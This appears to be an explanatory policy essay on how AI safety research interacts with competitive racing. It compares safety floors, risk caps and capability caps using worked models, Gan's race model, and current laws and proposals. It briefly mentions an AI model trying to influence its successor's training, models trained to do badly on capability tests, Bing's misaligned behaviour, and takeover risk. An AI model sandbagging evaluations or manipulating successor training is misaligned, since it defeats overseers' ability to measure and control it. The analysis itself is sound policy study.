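How much harm this does depends on how AI fails. If the danger falls steadily as safety methods improve, even partial progress is useful. In the worst case, early systems seem safe, alignment is much harder than companies realise, and a later system fails suddenly. Research that fixed the early failures would then make AI profitable and speed up deployment without doing much to prevent the disaster. The essay still favours continuing safety research for now, because stopping a research programme is easier than restarting one.

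The forum post predicting that reckless companies will reject new safety methods makes a pessimistic argument that does not rely on risk compensation. In this scenario, careful companies adopt the methods and slow down as a result. The reckless companies pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better AI to speed up their own research. A reckless company is then more likely to win, even though no company has become more reckless.

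Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5 percent risk of disaster and a reckless company's a 20 percent risk. If the two are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. A new method lowers the careful company's risk to 3 percent but also slows it down. If its chance of winning drops below about 44 percent, the overall risk rises above 12.5 percent.

The events of 2026 give this argument mixed support. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so caution can slow a company down. But the safeguards on Fable 5 let Anthropic sell a model it would otherwise have kept from most customers.

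Reckless companies may also adopt safety practices to compete for staff. Amodei says that new Anthropic employees tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account, and a practice that helps a company recruit may not prevent disasters.

Guest and colleagues remain confident that alignment work can do far more good than harm if its supporters guard against these problems. Besides licensing, they suggest limiting how many companies could deploy a dangerous system on their own, for example by controlling access to very large computing clusters and protecting powerful models from theft. They acknowledge that controls on computing could concentrate power.

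### A shared picture of the danger

The reader who doubted that developers were holding back had a second reply, which applies even if developers start to hold back. When everyone is being careful, the greatest danger may come from the one company that underestimates the risk and goes ahead. Much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is and how much each precaution helps, which makes a company less likely to underestimate the risk.

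A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose five companies could each deploy a system with a true risk of 20 percent, and each will deploy it if it estimates the risk at below 10 percent. If their estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true risk, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance that at least one company deploys is 58 percent. If better research halves the standard deviation, the chance falls to 11 percent.

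Trammell welcomed this reply. In his model, a test that reveals danger does not count as safety technology, because it doesn't make any system safer. A company that learns from it that it has underestimated the risk will choose less capability. If most safety research reveals danger in this way, he wrote, the worry about risk compensation is a reason to keep it focused on doing so. This view fits the decisions of 2026, when evaluations helped persuade Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI to delay Astra.

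But a shared estimate of the danger can also be wrong. The calculation assumes that the companies make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they may all underestimate the danger, and their agreement will make them more confident.

Guest and colleagues call a related problem a false sense of security. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved in visibly misaligned ways after its release in 2023. Microsoft could probably have prevented much of this with existing methods, but those methods might not have worked on more capable systems. The failure did little harm and made more people aware of the problem, so Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not prevent it. They recommend that researchers state clearly whether a method is expected to work on more capable systems, and that outside auditors check companies'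 claims about the safety of their systems.

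## Minimum safety rules, risk limits and capability limits

AI companies now release some models only when their safeguards are good enough, so better safeguards can let them release more capable systems sooner. A government could respond with a safety floor, a risk cap or a capability cap. A safety floor sets a minimum for safety effort or safety measures without limiting capability. A risk cap limits the probability of disaster that a developer may accept. A capability cap limits how capable a deployed system may be, or how fast capability may grow.

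### One breakthrough under different rules

The example below is a new calculation, not one from the papers. It uses the survival function exp(−*C*/*S*), as in the earlier ratio contest with *V* = 5 and *m* = 1. Without any rule, the two companies choose *C* = 0.36*S*, which gives a risk of 30 percent.

Suppose a minimum safety rule makes both companies do enough safety work to raise *S* from 1 to 2. They then raise capability from 0.36 to 0.71, and the risk stays at 30 percent.

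Under a risk cap of 5 percent, *C*/*S* can be at most 0.051, because exp(−0.051) is 0.95. Doubling *S* therefore doubles the capability that the companies may deploy. Under a capability cap of 0.2, the risk is 1 − exp(−0.2/*S*), which falls as *S* rises.

| Safety technology | Capability, no cap | Risk, no cap | Capability, 5% risk cap | Risk, 5% risk cap | Capability, cap of 0.2 | Risk, cap of 0.2 |
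|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 | 0.36 | 30% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| *S* = 2 | 0.71 | 30% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.2 | 9.5% |
| *S* = 4 | 1.43 | 30% | 0.21 | 5% | 0.2 | 4.9% |
| *S* = 8 | 2.86 | 30% | 0.41 | 5% | 0.2 | 2.5% |

With or without the risk cap, the companies compensate fully, but the cap keeps the risk at 5 percent instead of 30. The capability cap works like a performance boundary, so every further safety improvement lowers the risk. But it has no effect when safety technology is very poor, because the companies would choose a capability below the cap anyway (0.18 at *S* = 0.5).

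A safety floor lowers risk once a capability cap is in place. If the floor raises *S* from 2 to 4, the risk falls from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Under a risk cap, the same floor only lets the companies deploy more capable systems.

Risk caps and capability caps also give companies different incentives to do safety research. Under a risk cap, a company can deploy a more capable system only if it makes its systems safer, so the research has a commercial reward. Under a fixed capability cap, the research doesn't allow the company to deploy a more capable system, and much of the benefit of lower risk goes to other people. A government that relied on a capability cap might therefore also need a minimum safety rule to keep safety research going.

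### What the limits cost

To compare the benefits that each cap gives up, suppose the public values capability for its own sake. Life without the technology is worth 20 units of capability, and a disaster is worth 0. The expected value for the public is then the survival probability times (20 + *C*):

| Safety technology | No cap | 5% risk cap | Capability cap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 4 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
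| *S* = 8 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| *S* = 16 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| *S* = 32 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 20.1 |

Without the technology, the value would be 20. The public would be better off with no deployment than with unregulated deployment until *S* reaches about 24. At *S* = 32, both caps do more harm than good, and the capability cap does the most harm because it never lets companies use better safety technology to offer more.

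A government could raise the capability cap as safety technology improves. But if it raised the cap in proportion to *S*, the risk would stop falling and the rule would become a risk cap.

The point at which the caps become too strict depends on how much is at stake. If life without the technology were worth 200 units instead of 20, perhaps because the public gave weight to future generations, unregulated deployment would be worse than no deployment until *S* reached about 240. The example also assumes that the benefits of capability never level off. If they did, the caps would reduce those benefits by less.

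### A safety floor in Gan's race

A safety floor alone achieves nothing in the simple example, but Gan's model gives a more favourable result. In that model, three labs race from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers, and the race takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and stronger models make research more productive, so the labs need about 15 months for the first half of the distance and only 3 for the second.

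Using a dangerous model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to danger.

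Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the whole race, for labs to accept it. Labs that acted together would accept a reduction of 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab acting alone bears the full cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the hazard it removes, so it would require a reduction of 0.0075. It would also lose some of its chance of winning the commercial prize, which raises the requirement to 0.083.

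If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk of catastrophe would be about 6 percent instead of 75. This 69-point gap arises because the labs are in a contest and because each ignores most of the hazard from its own research. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first counts all of the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates is also more willing to take risks for the prize.

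If a government makes every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and the best joint pace, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Solving Gan's equations with research kept at 50 percent of compute gives a risk of about 46 percent. The labs instead raise research to 75 percent, which loses about a quarter of the safety gain. The loss is this small because the labs have limited room to respond. In the simple example, companies could double their capability with no penalty. Here all the labs are heading for the same final capability and choose only how fast to get there, and going from 50 to 75 percent research shortens the race only from 18 months to about 16. The floor also limits their speed, because it reserves the remaining chips for safety and so prevents the labs from raising research above 75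 percent.

### Adding a limit on speed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested combining a minimum safety requirement with a direct limit on research. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable.

Applying Gan's equations to that proposal gives an estimated race length of about 33 months and a risk of about 12 percent. The AI Futures Project expects the safety research to advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If so, the estimates become about 28 months and about 19 percent, still far below the 53.6 percent risk with the floor alone.

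In Gan's model, limiting research to 5 percent of compute without raising the safety share lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Adding the safety floor lowers it by another 28 percentage points, compared with 21 when labs are free to race. Safety research helps more when progress is slower because labs have more time to learn from it before they reach the most dangerous systems.

### How much depends on the assumptions

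Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on research, so the model is no test of whether the contest is really that strong.

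If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest would account for 44 percent of the gap on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no contest makes labs choose 50 percent research, because the danger is too small to hold them back that much. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race. The calibration also fails if the race lasts less than about 13 months.

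The case for slowing down also depends heavily on labs learning from safety research. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, so racing labs wouldn't slow down and a common rule wouldn't require them to.

The very low risks under a common rule also require extreme restraint. In the baseline, labs would do almost no capability research and take nearly six years. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent instead of 6 percent. A government that expected to secure only a short delay should not plan on the lower figure.

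### Publishing capability research

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, labs would slow to the best joint pace even with no limit on speed. No lab could get ahead, so going faster would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward equally, so each lab would weigh all the added danger against its own gain from arriving earlier.

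Real publication is unlikely to work this well. If labs published after a delay, each would have a head start for the length of the delay, and they could keep their best work private. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use the published research. It also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, not the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with the published methods.

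### What current rules and proposals limit

Most rules already in effect are safety floors, and the main proposals for stronger caps are not yet law.

| Rule or proposal | Safety floor | Risk cap | Capability cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls and audits | None | None | Voluntary |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Testing, security and incident reports | Duty to reduce risks, with no numerical limit | None | Law |
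| California's frontier AI law | Published safety framework and incident reports | Thresholds that developers choose | None | Law |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Risk assessments, tests and outside evaluators | Power to block risky training | Waits between generations of models | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project's safety-case regime | None | Around 1% per company per month | None | Proposal |

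President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its title refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

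Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan objects that the accord does not address how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, audits can lead companies to do more or better safety research, but each company still gains as much from speeding up as it would without audits. Making the same commitments compulsory would not change this. The conclusion may be too strong for audits that find serious problems, because the accord also asks companies to fix what their auditors find. Fixing these problems before release could delay an AI system, a possibility Gan's model does not include.

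### The laws in Europe and California

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a maximum probability of disaster. A voluntary code of practice asks developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and not to proceed if a model's risks exceed that level. A developer that signs the code in effect sets its own risk cap, and better safety technology would let it deploy more capable models within that cap.

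The scope of the duty to report incidents is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it depends on how regulators define a serious incident. The institute recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving developers stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. However, each developer chooses its own thresholds and may change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law makes it easier to see whether a company is relaxing its standards, but it does not prevent the company from releasing a more dangerous model because it has better safeguards.

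### Amodei's proposed speed limits

In November 2026, Amodei proposed US legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The assessments and tests are minimum safety rules. The speed limits include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

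A fixed wait is a limit on how fast capabilities advance. Better safety technology would not shorten it, so companies could not use a breakthrough to skip it. Over six generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add 12 weeks. The longer waits would be a substantial delay if the race would otherwise take 18 months, but they would add much less than the 51 months added under Gan's common rule.

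The proposals have met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Equal waits would tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. This is a reason to suspect a leading company's motives, but it does not show that the waits would fail to reduce risk.

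Congress may soon become more receptive to AI legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders support such legislation. The White House could still resist, since Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### A limit of 1 percent per month

The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best kind of rule in principle. Outside assessors with as much access as employees would study each company's safety case (its argument that its plans are safe enough) and estimate the risk over a coming period. The government would average these estimates and require each company to keep its average below a limit. In the group's worked example, this would lower the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the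 United States ahead of China.

In the example, three companies each take on an average risk of about 1 percent per month. If their risks were independent, the total risk would reach 40 percent in 17 months and 66 percent in 36. Because the total also depends on how many companies there are and how long the dangerous period lasts, a monthly limit on each company does not limit the total risk.

For the same reason, compensation under a monthly limit can be partial. Suppose better safety technology lets the three companies move faster while each stays at 1 percent risk per month, and they finish in 12 months instead of 17. The total risk would fall from 40 to 30 percent, because they would be in danger for less time.

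One percent per month is still a very high risk. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours. But the group thinks even 1 percent may be extremely difficult to achieve if AI progress becomes very fast.

The main advantage of the risk cap is that it rewards any precaution that works, including slower but safer methods of building AI. For example, a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training would have a reason to withdraw the model, as well as to develop the next one more slowly.

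### Measuring and enforcing the rules

A risk cap is the hardest of the rules to measure. If assessors in the simple example believed that safety technology was twice as good as it is, they would allow twice as much capability as they should under the 5 percent cap, and the true risk would be almost 10 percent. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe. A government could also use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit that applied equally to everyone.

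Regulators can enforce a capability cap without estimating *S*, but they still have to measure capability. If tests detected only half of it, a cap of 0.2 would allow a true capability of 0.4, and the risk at *S* = 2 would be 18 percent instead of 9.5 percent. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research.

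The group also proposes a limit that needs no capability score. Companies could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would need to decide which uses count as AI research, but checking a model's age is easier than estimating its danger. The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, which is when the extra time would be most useful. A fixed limit on research compute, by contrast, provides most of its extra time while systems are still relatively weak.

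If a rule requires companies to assign a minimum share of their chips to safety research, auditors can count the chips but may not be able to tell whether the work on them improves safety or capability, since much research does both. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because its rivals would get the results. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

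Enforcement also requires staff and legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to carry out an evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline for finishing its evaluation. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up, the requirement would have little force. The framework would also need a clear definition of a critical safety incident. The institute notes that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after passing a law on the subject.

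### Rivals outside the rules

A national rule does not bind companies in other countries. Suppose one of the two companies in the simple example is under a 5 percent risk cap and the other is abroad with no cap. The foreign company's best choice is a capability of 0.18*S*, which gives an overall risk of 16 percent. This is about half the unregulated risk, because the foreign company no longer needs as much capability to stay ahead. But it now wins 78 percent of the time, instead of half.

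With a domestic capability cap of 0.2 instead, overall risk falls from 21 percent at *S* = 2 to 12 percent at *S* = 8, while the foreign company's chance of winning rises from 70 to 84 percent. A government that cared mainly about avoiding disaster might accept either rule, but one that regarded a foreign victory as nearly as bad as a disaster would not.

Gan finds that if just one of three labs slows to the best joint pace, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would bring.

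The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. The limits would have this effect only as long as Chinese companies depended on American progress.

To bring more countries under the same rules, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify national regulations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would put pressure on countries that depend on imports, but much less on one that could make enough advanced chips itself.

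The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The two governments could do this before agreeing on a limit, and being able to check compliance would make a later limit easier to accept.
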